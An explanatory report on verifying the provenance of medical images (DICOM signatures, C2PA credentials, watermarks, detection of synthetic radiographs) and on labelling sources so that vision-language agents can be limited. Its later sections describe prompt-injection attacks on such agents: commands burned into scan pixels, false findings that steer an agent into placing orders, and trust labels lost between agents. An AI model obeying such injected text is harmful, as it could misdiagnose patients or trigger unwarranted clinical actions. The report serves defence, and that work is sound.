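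The committee's security working group has drafted replacements. *Cryptography Update for Digital Signature and Media Storage Security* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) proposes four new signature profiles based on RSA, the algorithm in use now, and four based on elliptic curves, a newer method. The RSA profiles would drop MD5 and SHA-1 and require keys of at least 3,072 bits. A product that supported only the new profiles could not verify old signatures in archives. A summary by DICOM describes a way around this problem, which is to let a product declare separately which algorithms it signs with and which it can verify.

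### Tampered CT scans and encrypted connections

In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky and colleagues (2019) gave an early demonstration of the kind of attack that signatures should detect. They used deep learning to add lung cancers to CT scans and to remove real ones, and the altered scans misled experienced radiologists and a cancer-detection model. In a covert penetration test, they also intercepted and manipulated scans on a working hospital's network.

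If the scanner had signed those files, verification would have failed after the edit, however realistic the tumour looked, but it would have succeeded if the archive had signed them on arrival, because they had already been edited by then. Checking a scanner's signature would also detect a false sentence typed across a scan, which takes far less skill than faking a tumour.

Transport encryption, such as the TLS protocol that also protects web traffic, is another defence against interception. The scanner and the archive set up temporary keys, so anyone between them sees only scrambled data, and the receiving system detects any change made in transit. The protection ends when the file arrives. A person with access to the archive's disk can still edit the file, and a later recipient can't tell from the file whether an earlier connection was encrypted.

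An encrypted connection identifies only the system at the other end. If an outside clinic forwards an altered scan over a properly encrypted connection, the hospital knows that the clinic's server sent it, but not who made or edited it. A digital signature travels with the file through every archive, disc and download, but doesn't keep the contents secret. A hospital needs both, particularly if its scanners cannot sign images. In that case, the best available option is to encrypt the connection from the scanner and have the archive sign each image as soon as it arrives, which leaves only a short time in which someone could alter the image unnoticed.

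Software could look for traces of editing in the pixels of unsigned images, including old files and files from unknown sources. But such a detector can only estimate how likely an edit is, and one trained on fake lung tumours may miss other kinds of editing. Scanners also routinely burn text into images by replacing pixels with letters, so a detector that correctly flagged overwritten areas would flag nearly every ultrasound frame.

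### Harmless changes that break a signature

Most changes to a signed file are routine, and many of them invalidate the signature.

De-identification, the removal of personal details before research or teaching, nearly always invalidates an image's existing digital signatures. The de-identified image counts as a new file and gets a new identifier, which is one of the attributes that every Creator and Authorization signature must cover. If the software also blacks out a name burned into the picture, the pixels change too. DICOM allows the old header values to stay in the file in encrypted form so that an authorised recipient can restore them, but the blacked-out area can't be restored unless the complete original pixel data is stored with them.

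A header correction invalidates a signature if it changes data the signature covers. Correcting a misspelt name leaves a minimal Creator signature intact but invalidates an Authorization signature that covered the name. Moving an image to the right study can change the study identifier, which invalidates both signatures.

Lossy compression alters the pixel values, so the digest no longer matches. The signature may also fail when every pixel is unchanged, because compressed pixel data is stored in fragments and an archive may divide it differently. DICOM (2026) mentions other trivial causes, such as an archive trimming spaces from the end of a value or writing a number in another form.

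Converting a DICOM image to PNG discards the header, including the signature. Even if someone copied the signature into the PNG, it would not match, because it also covers attributes that the PNG lacks.

A failed signature therefore shows only that something changed. Blocking every such image would probably stop many good scans for each altered one, and staff would soon look for a way round the check. Letting them all through would make the signatures useless. It's better to prevent the harmless failures, so that the remaining ones are worth attention. For that purpose, DICOM (2026) defines a way of running an archive in which the archive forwards every value bit for bit and may add new attributes only if existing signatures stay valid.

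### Verify, convert, sign again

Digital signatures do not survive conversion to PNG, so a hospital has to verify them beforehand and create a new one afterwards. It can model this process on the rules for archives that cannot forward files unchanged. These archives verify signatures on arrival wherever possible. Before sending a file on, they remove any signature that may have become invalid and add a new one over the attributes they were able to verify.

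A gateway in front of a VLM could work in a similar way. It would first store the DICOM file unchanged and check the signature, the certificate and the list of signed attributes. It would then convert the image to PNG with fixed settings and calculate a digest of each file. Finally, it would create a record and sign it with its own key. The record would contain both digests, the original file's identifier, the time, the result of the check and the conversion settings, including the window for a CT slice and whether the gateway drew any overlay text into the image.

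The DICOM standard already has attributes for its side of this link. An object that refers to another file can include the identifier and value of that file's signature, or a digest if the file has none, so that a later reader can detect a change. A PNG has no such attributes, so the gateway can keep its record in a database or use Content Credentials, a format for signed provenance records in ordinary image files.

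Just before the PNG goes to the provider, software compares its digest with the one in the record. If somebody has added a caption or pasted in another patient's image since the conversion, the digests differ and the software can refuse to send the file. This works only if the hospital's software sends the file, not if a clinician uploads it on a web page.

The new signature is weaker evidence about the scanner than the old one, because a recipient of the PNG cannot check the scanner's signature against it and has to trust that the gateway verified the original and converted it correctly. Keeping the original lets an auditor who also has the PNG and the settings repeat the conversion and compare the results. An attacker who steals the gateway's key can produce valid records for any image, so this key needs better protection than those of individual scanners.

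The record must also state what the gateway could not verify. If the gateway signed every PNG the same way, an unsigned file of unknown origin would come out with a valid hospital signature and look as reliable as one from the hospital's own CT scanner. "No signature on the original" is an acceptable entry, as long as later software reads it.

### Images from outside the hospital

Provenance information matters most for images that arrive on discs or through upload portals, but it is most often missing for these images. Some of them are JPEGs with no DICOM header.

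DICOM's Instance Origin Status attribute marks an image as LOCAL or IMPORTED. According to DICOM, the archive would typically enter LOCAL for files that arrive from a scanner in the hospital and IMPORTED for files from a disc reader or an external gateway. The receiving archive should overwrite any value the sender gave, since an image that was local at one hospital is imported at the next.

The standard leaves each hospital to decide what counts as local and how to recognise it. One suggestion is to use the name the sending program uses to identify itself on the network. An attacker on the network could probably imitate this name, so a hospital would do better to rely on the certificate from an encrypted connection or on a separate entry point for outside files.

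An image that the hospital made, exported, deleted and later received back is harder to classify. According to DICOM, the archive may be unable to determine that the image was once local, and the institution's name in the header may not be enough to establish this. A valid signature from one of the hospital's own scanners solves the problem by showing that the image is the hospital's own and that the signed parts have not changed in transit.

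Signatures from other institutions are less useful, because the recipient has to know which certificates to trust. DICOM leaves each site to create and distribute certificates, and a site may issue its own. A radiologist who opens a properly signed CD from another hospital may therefore learn only that the file is intact and that its signer is unknown. To verify the signer, the two hospitals would have to exchange certificates in advance or agree on a common issuer.

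The draft by Zhang, Ge and colleagues also updates DICOM's rules for secure CDs, DVDs and Blu-ray discs, which store each file in an encrypted envelope that can include a digital signature. The envelope protects the file until somebody opens it, after which the hospital has an ordinary DICOM file and needs another way to protect it.

When hospitals import outside studies, they routinely replace the patient number with their own, which invalidates any signature that covered the old number. The importing software should therefore verify signatures before it changes anything and keep an exact copy of what it received. It can then list itself in the Contributing Equipment Sequence and sign the new version. The sequence has codes for importing from portable media and for digitising film.

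For an unsigned JPEG from a portal, the hospital can sign only a statement of receipt, which records the file's digest, the time and the account that uploaded it. If text is later found on the image, the hospital can use this record to establish whether the text was there on arrival. The statement doesn't make the image any more trustworthy, since somebody could have added a false diagnosis before the upload.

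### How common signatures are

The standard allows signatures but does not require them. Even a product that supports the Creator signature does not have to sign every file it creates. OFFIS's *SiCreatorProfile Class Reference* documents support for the Creator signature in DCMTK, a free and widely used collection of DICOM programs. A manufacturer could therefore add signing without writing the code from scratch, but the reference does not show how many have done so.

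The security working group's draft contains mixed evidence about how widely DICOM signatures are used. It mentions "decades of old signatures" that future products may have to verify, so some systems must have produced them. But it also states that the certificate format in the current rules dates from 1993 and that most certificate issuers, systems and software libraries no longer support it. A hospital that wanted to start signing now could have trouble obtaining a compliant certificate, which suggests that few are doing so, though this is an inference rather than a count.

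A hospital can get the relevant figures from its own archive by counting how many files from each scanner contain a signature and how many of those signatures are valid. If no scanner signs its images, the gateway can't treat a missing signature as a sign of tampering, and an attacker who edits a signed file from elsewhere can delete the signature to hide the edit. But if the gateway has a list of scanners that sign every image, an unsigned file that supposedly comes from one of them is suspicious. Introducing signing one scanner at a time is therefore useful, because each scanner's images become harder to fake once it is on the list.

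## Content Credentials and watermarks for photographs and screenshots

A phone photograph of a mole, a snapshot taken through a microscope and a screenshot of a PACS viewer all reach the hospital as ordinary image files, without a DICOM header to sign. The main provenance standard for such files is Content Credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose participants include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. A Content Credential is a signed record of what made a picture and what software has done to it since. The record usually sits in the image file's metadata, where it is easy to lose, so C2PA also allows invisible watermarks and fingerprints to be used to find it again.

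### What the record contains

When a patient photographs a mole with a phone that supports the C2PA standard, the phone creates a record called a manifest (C2PA specification, version 2.3, 2026).

1. It writes assertions, which are statements about the photograph. They can include details of the camera, the location and a thumbnail of the picture.
2. It calculates a hash of the file and adds this as another assertion. C2PA calls it the hard binding, because it can match only this file and not, for example, a resized copy.
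3. It lists the assertions, with a hash of each, in a claim.
4. It signs the claim and attaches the signer's certificate.
5. It embeds the manifest in the JPEG.

A program called a validator later checks the hard binding, the hashes of the assertions and the signature. If the picture, an assertion or the claim has changed, at least one check fails. C2PA permits only the SHA-2 family of hash functions, whereas DICOM still allows MD5 and SHA-1.

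The documentation of one C2PA software library, docs.rs' *Enum ValidationState*, lists three results of checking a record. "Invalid" means the record is malformed or fails the checks, although the library may also return it if validation is off. "Valid" means the hashes and the signature match. "Trusted" means the signer's certificate also traces to an issuer on a trust list. C2PA maintains a list of issuers that supply certificates to cameras and software, and C2PA (2025) describes a second list for services that certify timestamps. A record signed with a self-made certificate can be Valid, so a hospital should ask for Trusted.

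The certificate normally identifies a device or program, not a person. C2PA says its core specification leaves out human identity to protect privacy, though extensions can add it. A Trusted record may therefore show what kind of phone took the photograph, but the hospital needs other evidence, such as the patient's login, to establish whose skin is in it.

When other software edits the picture, it adds a new manifest and keeps the old one as an "ingredient". The file then contains a chain of records that can go back to the camera. Only the newest, called the active manifest, has a hash that a validator can compare with the current file.

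### A photograph of a mole, cropped and captioned

The patient now crops the photograph, types a diagnosis next to the mole and uploads the result. The hospital's validator's findings depend on the software used for these steps.

| Route of the photograph | Result | What the hospital learns |
|---|---|---|
| Straight from the phone, unedited | Trusted | A known type of device signed this picture |
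| An editor that supports the standard | Trusted, with the crop and the caption in the history | Somebody added text, which may be true or false |
| An editor that ignores the standard and leaves the old record in the file | Invalid | Something changed after signing |
| An editor or platform that removes the metadata | No record | Nothing about the picture's origin |

Editing software that supports C2PA first checks the phone's manifest and stores the result. It then records its own changes, hashes the new file and signs with its own certificate. Version 2.3 of C2PA added more specific entries for resizing, markup and redaction. As with a PNG from the DICOM gateway, the hospital has to rely on the editing software's check of the original.

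The captioned photograph gets the same top-level result as the untouched one. Hospital software that checks only for "Trusted" would let the caption through to the model, so it also needs to read the history and hold back pictures with added text. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non Synthetic Content* (2026) describes how a record can mark the region of an image that AI has changed. An editor could mark a caption's position in a similar way so that the hospital's software can locate it.

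The phone's thumbnail can help too, since it shows the mole without the caption. But it may also show what the patient wanted to crop out, such as a face. The specification allows the editor to redact the thumbnail if the new record notes the removal, but it doesn't allow the editor to redact the list of actions or the hard binding.

If the patient edits the picture in a program that ignores the standard, the Invalid result doesn't show whether they trimmed the border or wrote a diagnosis on it. If a program that supports the standard later opens the file and signs a new version, that version can come out as Trusted, even though its history has no record of the added text. C2PA allows this because it treats the new signer as implicitly vouching for earlier unrecorded changes. The new manifest should still contain the failed check on the phone's version, so the hospital's software should search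 the whole chain for failures.

The most common outcome is probably that the record is lost. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads among the causes. The software engineer Sean Goedecke gives the example of a signed image that is sent as a Facebook message and has no manifest when the recipient downloads it. A hospital's own portal can also remove the manifest if it shrinks photographs on arrival, so the check has to come before any resizing.

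Asked whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials, C2PA answers "Maybe". For patients' photographs, distrust would achieve little now because hardly any images have credentials. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*, a news media standards body's running count, found manifests in 15 of 6,845 sampled images (0.22%) by July 2026. The sample did not consist of medical photographs, but a hospital that rejected every picture without a manifest would probably reject nearly all of them.

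### Faults in the standard and its validators

In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues present what they call the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. They conclude that the system does not meet its security goals and advise against relying on it yet for high-stakes uses such as legal evidence.

C2PA does not require validators to check whether a certificate's issuer has revoked it, partly because the check can reveal what a user is looking at. In one demonstration, a photographer got a Nikon Z6 III camera to sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. More than six months later, an Adobe validator still reported the signature as valid and another company's validator reported it as invalid, but neither showed that the certificate had been revoked.

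The researchers also changed the GPS location in a photograph from a Pixel 10 Pro phone without invalidating its signature. The standard lets a hash skip parts of the file, and the phone had stored the location in a skipped part. In other tests they replaced the timestamp of a signed image, again without detection. An image from a pilot project in Arizona passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. Under C2PA's specification, a photograph's manifest is meant to stay valid indefinitely, and hospitals often keep records for many years.

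These faults differ in how much they matter for text in images. The GPS and timestamp edits didn't change the picture, and a caption typed across the pixels would normally still break the hash. Skipped metadata could be a problem, since text there also misled the models that Güler and colleagues tested. A hospital can prevent this by deleting the metadata after verifying the file. A misused signing key is worse, and to guard against it the hospital can check whether the certificate has been revoked when the file arrives, though the standard doesn't require this, and store the result with the file in case the certificate expires.

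C2PA certifies products through a conformance programme, but according to Golaszewski and colleagues it does so without a technical review. C2PA adopted some of their suggestions in version 2.3 of its specification but addressed none of the rest in version 2.4, from April 2026.

### Content Credentials in medicine

It is unclear whether any hospital uses Content Credentials in routine care. C2PA's explainer describes seven uses, none of them medical. They include journalism, human rights evidence and labelling retouched advertisements. Image formats such as JPEG, PNG, GIF and TIFF can hold a manifest, but DICOM cannot. A hospital could store a manifest for a DICOM image outside the file, but a DICOM signature already does that job.

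The standard would be more useful on equipment that the hospital controls. A clinic's phone or microscope camera could sign each picture and send it straight to the hospital's gateway, without passing through a social media platform that might strip the signed record. A PACS viewer could also sign the screenshots it exports. C2PA lets organisations define their own assertions, so the viewer could record the identifier of the DICOM image on the screen and whether the viewer drew any overlay text. A screenshot taken with the computer's own function would have no such record.

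These uses need manufacturers to agree on what the medical assertions mean. They would not help with pictures from patients' own phones, which pass through software the hospital does not choose.

### Recovering a lost record

A watermark or a fingerprint can reconnect a stripped photograph with its manifest if a database holds a copy of the manifest. An invisible watermark is a pattern of small pixel changes that people can't see but a detector can read, and it can encode a reference to the manifest. A fingerprint doesn't require any change to the picture. Software calculates it from the image content so that near-duplicates get similar values, then searches the database for a match.

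C2PA calls invisible watermarks and fingerprints soft bindings. They still match after changes that would make a hash check fail, such as resizing or compression, so they cannot prove that a picture is unaltered. If a phone photograph of a mole reached a hospital with an added caption and no metadata, a soft binding could lead the hospital to the phone's original manifest. The hospital could then compare the upload with the thumbnail stored there and notice the caption.

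A fingerprint can also match the wrong record. Two photographs of the same mole taken six months apart may look nearly identical, and so may normal chest radiographs of two different patients. The hospital would have to test how often false matches occur with its own images. An attacker could also try to cause a false match. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) cites work on images crafted to inherit the history of a legitimate image.

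Some watermarks survive attacks better than others. *WARP* (2026) tested watermarking methods against 34 kinds of attack, with detectors set to falsely flag only one in 10,000 unmarked images. When an attacker had another AI model redraw the image, the methods that survived best were those an AI generator applies while creating a picture. These methods can't be used on camera photographs, which have to be watermarked after they are taken.

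Google adds a watermark called SynthID to images from its AI systems. According to *Beyond Generation* (2026), SynthID was designed to survive cropping and compression, but later research found that even basic alterations can weaken it. *MarkNull* (2026) tested deliberate removal on 20 images, and SynthID withstood one type of attack but failed against more advanced ones. The sample is too small to give reliable success rates, but the test shows that a determined attacker can remove the watermark.

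Watermarks are therefore better suited to handling accidents than deliberate attacks. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) recommends them for information that isn't critical to security, such as a note that AI made the image or a pointer to its Content Credentials. *Editing Away the Evidence* (2026) suggests combining them with signed metadata, which gives stronger guarantees as long as it remains intact. Because watermarks change pixels, a manufacturer would also need to show that a watermark on a diagnostic image doesn't hide or imitate a finding.

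A watermark from an AI generator is good evidence that AI made the picture or had a part in it. A missing watermark is not evidence that the picture is real, because some generators don't add one and people can remove them. The signed manifest and the watermark can also conflict, for example if the manifest describes a camera photograph but the pixels contain a generator's watermark. Software that checked only the signature would accept such a file. It makes more sense to check both and have a person review any conflict.

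Neither check should depend on what is visible in the picture. *Media Integrity and Authentication* warns that anyone can paste the Content Credentials logo onto an image. A VLM given such an image might treat the logo as evidence that it is authentic, just as models in the pathology study treated an invented cancer centre's logo as evidence of which organ was shown.

### Recognising synthetic radiographs

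Without a record or a watermark, someone has to judge from the picture whether it is real. Mickael Tordjman of the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai and colleagues tested how well radiologists can do this. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) reports that the study included 17 radiologists from 12 centres in six countries and 264 radiographs, half of them real. One set mixed real images of several body parts with images from GPT-4o, and the other mixed real chest radiographs with images from RoentGen, an open model from Stanford.

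ReachMD's *Radiologists Miss Deepfake Radiographs in Reader Study* (2026) reports that the 17 radiologists at first thought they were rating technical quality. When asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, only 7 recognised that some images were synthetic. Once the radiologists knew, they classified 75% of the GPT-4o set and 70% of the RoentGen set correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Individual scores on the GPT-4o set ranged from 58% to 92% and did not correlate with years of experience.

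Four VLMs did no better as a group. On the same set, GPT-4o scored 85%, GPT-5 83%, Llama 4 Maverick 59% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56% (57% in RSNA's account). GPT-4o had generated the images it was judging, a limitation that Diagnostic Imaging (2026) also reports. On the RoentGen set, the models scored between 52% and 89%. A hospital therefore can't rely on the model that reads a radiograph to detect a fake.

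The radiologists' diagnoses were about 92% accurate on both real and synthetic images, according to the urgent-care journal JUCM. An undetected fake fracture would therefore probably lead to a confident diagnosis. Common signs of a synthetic image included overly smooth bones and lungs that were too symmetrical, but newer generators may no longer produce these flaws.

A second study suggests that images from newer generators are harder to spot. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used image models from OpenAI and Google to make 1,280 radiographs that showed an enlarged heart, a collapsed lung, fluid around the lung or pneumonia. Four radiologists judged these and 320 real radiographs one at a time, without knowing what proportion were synthetic. They correctly identified 45.0% of the synthetic images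 and 92.4% of the real ones.

Half of the synthetic images came from a text description alone, and the radiologists caught 56.1% of those. For the other half, the generator also received a real, normal radiograph and added the disease to it. Detection fell to 34.0%, and to 30.2% for OpenAI's model. This second method is the greater concern for hospitals because a patient could turn their own healthy radiograph into false evidence of illness, such as for an insurance claim. The altered image would contain no suspicious text, and its ribs and lungs would be mostly the patient's own.

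Wang and colleagues showed the radiologists the altered images they had missed, each next to a real radiograph of the same disease. The radiologists identified the altered image in 79.1% of pairs for images from OpenAI's model and 84.4% for images from Google's, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A hospital rarely has such a pair. An earlier radiograph of the same patient might serve a similar purpose, but the study did not test this.

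Synthetic images made up 80% of the set, far more than in any hospital. Suppose the same detection rates held for 10,000 radiographs of which 1 in 100 was synthetic. The radiologists would catch 45 of the 100 fakes and wrongly suspect about 750 real images, or roughly 17 for every fake caught.

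## Using an image's source to limit what it can make the system do

A provenance check produces a finding about an image's source, for example that the hospital's own CT scanner made the file or that the file's signer is unknown. The finding protects patients only if software acts on it. One way to do this is to convert the finding into a trust label, a machine-readable mark of the image's source class that software uses to limit what the image can make the system do. A model could then still read a scan from an unknown clinic's disc, but the scan alone could not lead to a biopsy order.

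### A policy for four kinds of source

The hospital's gateway should set the label from its own checks, because a sender can fake header values and marks on the picture. If the gateway stores the label with the file's digest, nobody can move the label to a different image without being noticed. The policy below is an example that each hospital would need to adapt.

| Source class | Accepted | Scanned for text | Held for review | May trigger actions |
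|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified in-house acquisition | Yes | Yes | Only if the scan finds unexpected text | Yes, from a short approved list |
| Verified partner | Yes | Yes | If the text or the patient's identity does not match | Sorting into a worklist only |
| Unverified import | Yes, with an exact copy kept | Yes | Yes, before anyone files the report | No |
| Patient upload | Yes, with a record of receipt | Yes | Yes, before the model reads it | No |

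An unsigned image from the hospital's own scanner could count as in-house if it arrived over an encrypted connection and the archive signed it immediately. The system should treat an image with a failed signature or no label like an unverified import.

Even in-house images need a text scan, because the label describes where the image came from and not whether its content is true.

### How the label follows the data

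The table is easy to apply when one program reads one image, but harder to apply when an agent handles the image. An agent is a system in which a language model chooses and calls tools, such as functions that fetch a scan or order a test. By the time an agent places an order, the image may have been turned into a description, then a summary, then a line in a form. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) points out that OCR software and vision encoders may pass untrusted text to a language model with no enforced check on where the text came from.

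Information-flow control, a technique from older computer security research, keeps the label attached through all these steps. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents in a system called FIDES, which works roughly as follows.

1. Each piece of data that a tool returns gets a label. One part records integrity, meaning whether the source is trusted, and another records who may read the data.
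2. Anything made from several pieces inherits the restrictions of all of them. A summary of nine trusted scans and one untrusted scan is untrusted.
3. A model's output inherits the labels of everything the model received, since there is no precise way to trace which input shaped which word.
4. Before each tool call, ordinary software compares the labels with a policy. For a consequential action, the basic policy requires both the decision to call the tool and the values passed to it to be trusted. Otherwise the call does not run.

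The last step happens outside the model, so an injection that misleads the model cannot disable it. Defences inside the model are less dependable. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) cites OpenAI's automated attack system, GPT-Red, which consistently got past the defences of GPT-5.5.

If an agent reads a record with twelve in-house scans and one phone photograph, the whole conversation inherits the photograph's untrusted label, and the agent can order nothing afterwards. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the extreme case, called label explosion, in which every piece of data ends up with every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything. It suggests that authenticated provenance might justify narrower labels. This is a practical reason to verify signatures on partners' scans, because a verified scan would not restrict the agent.

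FIDES reduces the problem by storing untrusted data in a variable and showing the planning model only the variable's name. A second, "quarantined" model, which has no tools, can read the data and answer questions about it. The planning model can request the answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no, and a policy may then allow a consequential action based on it, because one bit is too small to contain an instruction. This exception makes sense for an email assistant that only has to check whether a message contains a meeting request. In radiology, the answer to "Is there a tumour?" is also one bit, but a wrong answer can harm the patient without containing any instruction, so a hospital should not apply the exception to findings.

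The other system from 2025 is Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends. Unlike FIDES, which plans one step at a time, CaMeL has a privileged model that receives only the user's request and writes the whole plan in advance as a short program. An interpreter then runs the program, sends untrusted content to a quarantined model, and records the sources and permitted readers of every value. It also checks the policy before each tool call. An instruction hidden in an image can change the value of a variable, but it can't add a step to the plan.

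### Security gained and tasks lost

Both systems have blocked attacks very well on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 simulated tasks in office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o. A basic agent without policy checks let 152 genuine attacks succeed, while FIDES with policy checks let none succeed. The benchmark counted three successes against FIDES, but the researchers inspected them and found that none had violated the policy. Without its policy checks, FIDES let 21 attacks through, so hiding the data was not enough to stop every attack.

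The cost was in ordinary work. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four settings, completion fell from 84% for the unprotected agent to 50% for FIDES. Some of the loss was intended. For example, several banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids.

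Outside tests of CaMeL show a similar tradeoff between security and task completion. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, tested an adapted version of CaMeL. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on the banking tasks. With policy checks on, it blocked every attack but completed 18 of 48 runs, about half as many as with the checks off.

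*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on industrial maintenance tasks shared by several agents. CaMeL lowered task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The tests used no security policies, so these figures measure only the effect of separating planning from data. None of these benchmarks involves medical images. A hospital could expect the blocking to carry over, since it depends on labels and not on the subject, but it would have to measure for itself how much useful work is lost.

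Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that labels can be lost when one agent passes data to another, which matters for any hospital with more than one agent. Suppose one agent reads scans and sends its findings to another that places orders. If the findings arrive in an ordinary request, the second agent treats them as its user's instructions. In the researchers' tests, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL and in 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately. All the remaining successful attacks crossed between agents in this way. No attack succeeded when they sent untrusted values through a separate channel with the labels intact.

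The label can also be lost earlier, when a tool extracts text from a picture. *Agentic AI Defense* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026) marks such text as untrusted as soon as a tool such as OCR produces it. Software outside the agents signs the mark and keeps its own record of what each agent has received, so a compromised agent cannot present a more trusted label. In the paper's test with 24 hidden texts, all attacks succeeded without the defence and none succeeded with it.

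### An imported scan and an order for a test

Suppose a physician asks an agent to read a new chest CT, draft a report, and order a follow-up scan if there is a suspicious nodule. The CT came on a disc from a clinic the hospital can't verify, so its label is "unverified import". The agent plans to fetch the scan, have a VLM list the findings, draft the report, and place the order if the findings include a nodule. The findings and the draft both inherit the scan's label.

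If someone burns a command into an image slice telling the agent to send the record elsewhere, the agent won't send it, because its plan contains no such step. Even if the agent tried, the policy would block the call.

A false sentence describing a nodule gets further because it satisfies the condition, so the agent tries to place an order that the physician's own request provided for. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering, in which the attacker uses false evidence to choose among existing steps without adding any. Isolating the planner does not prevent this, but the trust label can. Because the decision to order depended on untrusted findings, the policy stops the call and sends the request to a radiologist.

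For this to work, the software has to track the conditions an order depends on as well as the order's contents. Garby and colleagues show that CaMeL sometimes fails to track these conditions. When a condition is false and the program skips a line that would have changed a variable, the variable doesn't get the condition's label, even though its unchanged value reveals that the condition was false. For example, a plan might order a scan and then cancel it if the lungs are clear. If they aren't clear, the order stands without the condition's label, so the policy might not apply to it.

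A false sentence that denies a real nodule is worse, because the patient gets no follow-up. The condition evaluates to false, so the agent places no order and the policy has no tool call to check. A rule about forbidden actions can't prevent an omission, so the hospital also needs rules about what must happen. Nikolaou and colleagues' system supports such rules, for example that an open security ticket must eventually be resolved or escalated, and rejects plans that break them before any tool runs. A hospital could require every plan that reads an unverified import to include a radiologist's review.

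### Why the label cannot protect the diagnosis

In both versions of the false sentence, the draft report is wrong. A stricter label would not have helped, for the following reasons.

1. A diagnosis from an image is useful only if the image influences it. A model that gave the same answer for every scan would be perfectly secure and worthless.
2. Burned-in text reaches the model in the same pixels as the anatomy, and the same encoder processes both.
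3. The trust label applies to the whole image. It records the source and does not separate true parts from false ones.
4. A policy based on the label can therefore admit the anatomy and the text together or exclude them together.
5. Excluding both means giving up the diagnosis.

If the hospital wants a diagnosis from the image, the source label can limit what the system does afterward, but it cannot stop false text in the image from influencing the diagnosis.

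A defender can challenge the second premise. If software finds the text and removes it from the pixels, only the anatomy reaches the model. But this changes the image and requires a different control, which has its own errors. The argument shows that isolation is insufficient, but it doesn't show that the diagnosis is impossible to defend.

Research on agents outside medicine has reached the same limit. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an email could still manipulate the quarantined model into writing an empty summary. Garby and colleagues' own agent failed in only 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked it to read a file and pay as the file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), the only attack counted as successful was a hotel review that the agent quoted to the user, which the policy allowed.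 Garby and colleagues found similar failures in four independent systems and call them the "semantic limit of information-flow defences". *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) leaves open how to check the meaning of free-form content. An agent that pays bills only occasionally has to act on a file's content, but one that reads scans does so in every task.

### Second sources, abstention and sign-off

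One reply is to require a second source of evidence before accepting the diagnosis. This helps if the second source is independent of the image. The outside clinic's written report isn't independent if it came on the same disc, and a second model that looks at the same pixels isn't either. Foerster and colleagues tried two such checks on agents that operate a computer by reading screenshots. One compared the screenshot with the web page's underlying code, and the other used a different VLM to confirm the first VLM's answer. Attacks got past both, even when the researchers set the second check so strictly that it raised many false alarms.

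A new scan on the hospital's own equipment, or a biopsy, would provide independent evidence. The diagnosis would then rest mainly on that evidence, and the imported scan would serve as a reason to look for it. This is a reasonable way to use an untrusted image when the stakes justify another examination, but it is too expensive to do for every disc.

The agent can avoid the error by abstaining, which means giving no diagnosis. Abstaining on every unverified import is secure, but the hospital gets no help with those images. Abstaining only on the misleading ones would be more useful, but the model's confidence is a poor guide to which ones those are. In tests by Güler and colleagues, models did not become less confident on average when text had misled them. The decision to abstain therefore has to depend on signals from outside the model, such as a low trust label combined with text that a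 detector found on the image.

Human sign-off is the strongest of the three replies, because it can replace the label. When a radiologist has examined the scan and signed the report, the order rests on that person's judgement, and the policy can let it through. Garby and colleagues call the equivalent step in their system "endorsement". Their agent needed it to do tasks that depended on acting on a file's contents, but both successful attacks also exploited it. In their system the planning model writes the endorsement into the plan, whereas a hospital would have to reserve it for clinicians. Yocam and colleagues also found that an audited way to promote untrusted data raised the completion of legitimate tasks from 67% to 100%, while attacks still failed.

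The approval is only as reliable as the radiologist's examination of the image. A radiologist who reads only the draft sees a fluent report containing the false finding, and signing it makes that finding trusted. Costa and colleagues also warn of "confirmation fatigue", in which people asked to approve too many actions stop checking them, so the number of approvals requested matters too. At a minimum, the approval screen should show the original image beside the draft, with its source class and any text that software found in the pixels.

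## Finding text in the pixels

A program that searches the pixels for text can partly separate a false sentence from the anatomy around it, which a trust label cannot do. It has to run separately from the VLM, because the VLM doesn't produce a transcript of everything it reads. Steinberg and Gal traced text reading to layers around the middle of Qwen3-VL-4B and to early layers in Phi-4 and InternVL3.5. These layers also process the rest of the picture.

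Finding text involves three tasks: detecting whether and where an image contains text, transcribing it into characters, and judging whether it belongs there. Software that does one well may do the next badly. On an ultrasound frame labelled "LT BREAST", a detector draws a box around the label and a recogniser outputs the letters. A third step checks the label against the physician's order, which may have been for an examination of the right breast.

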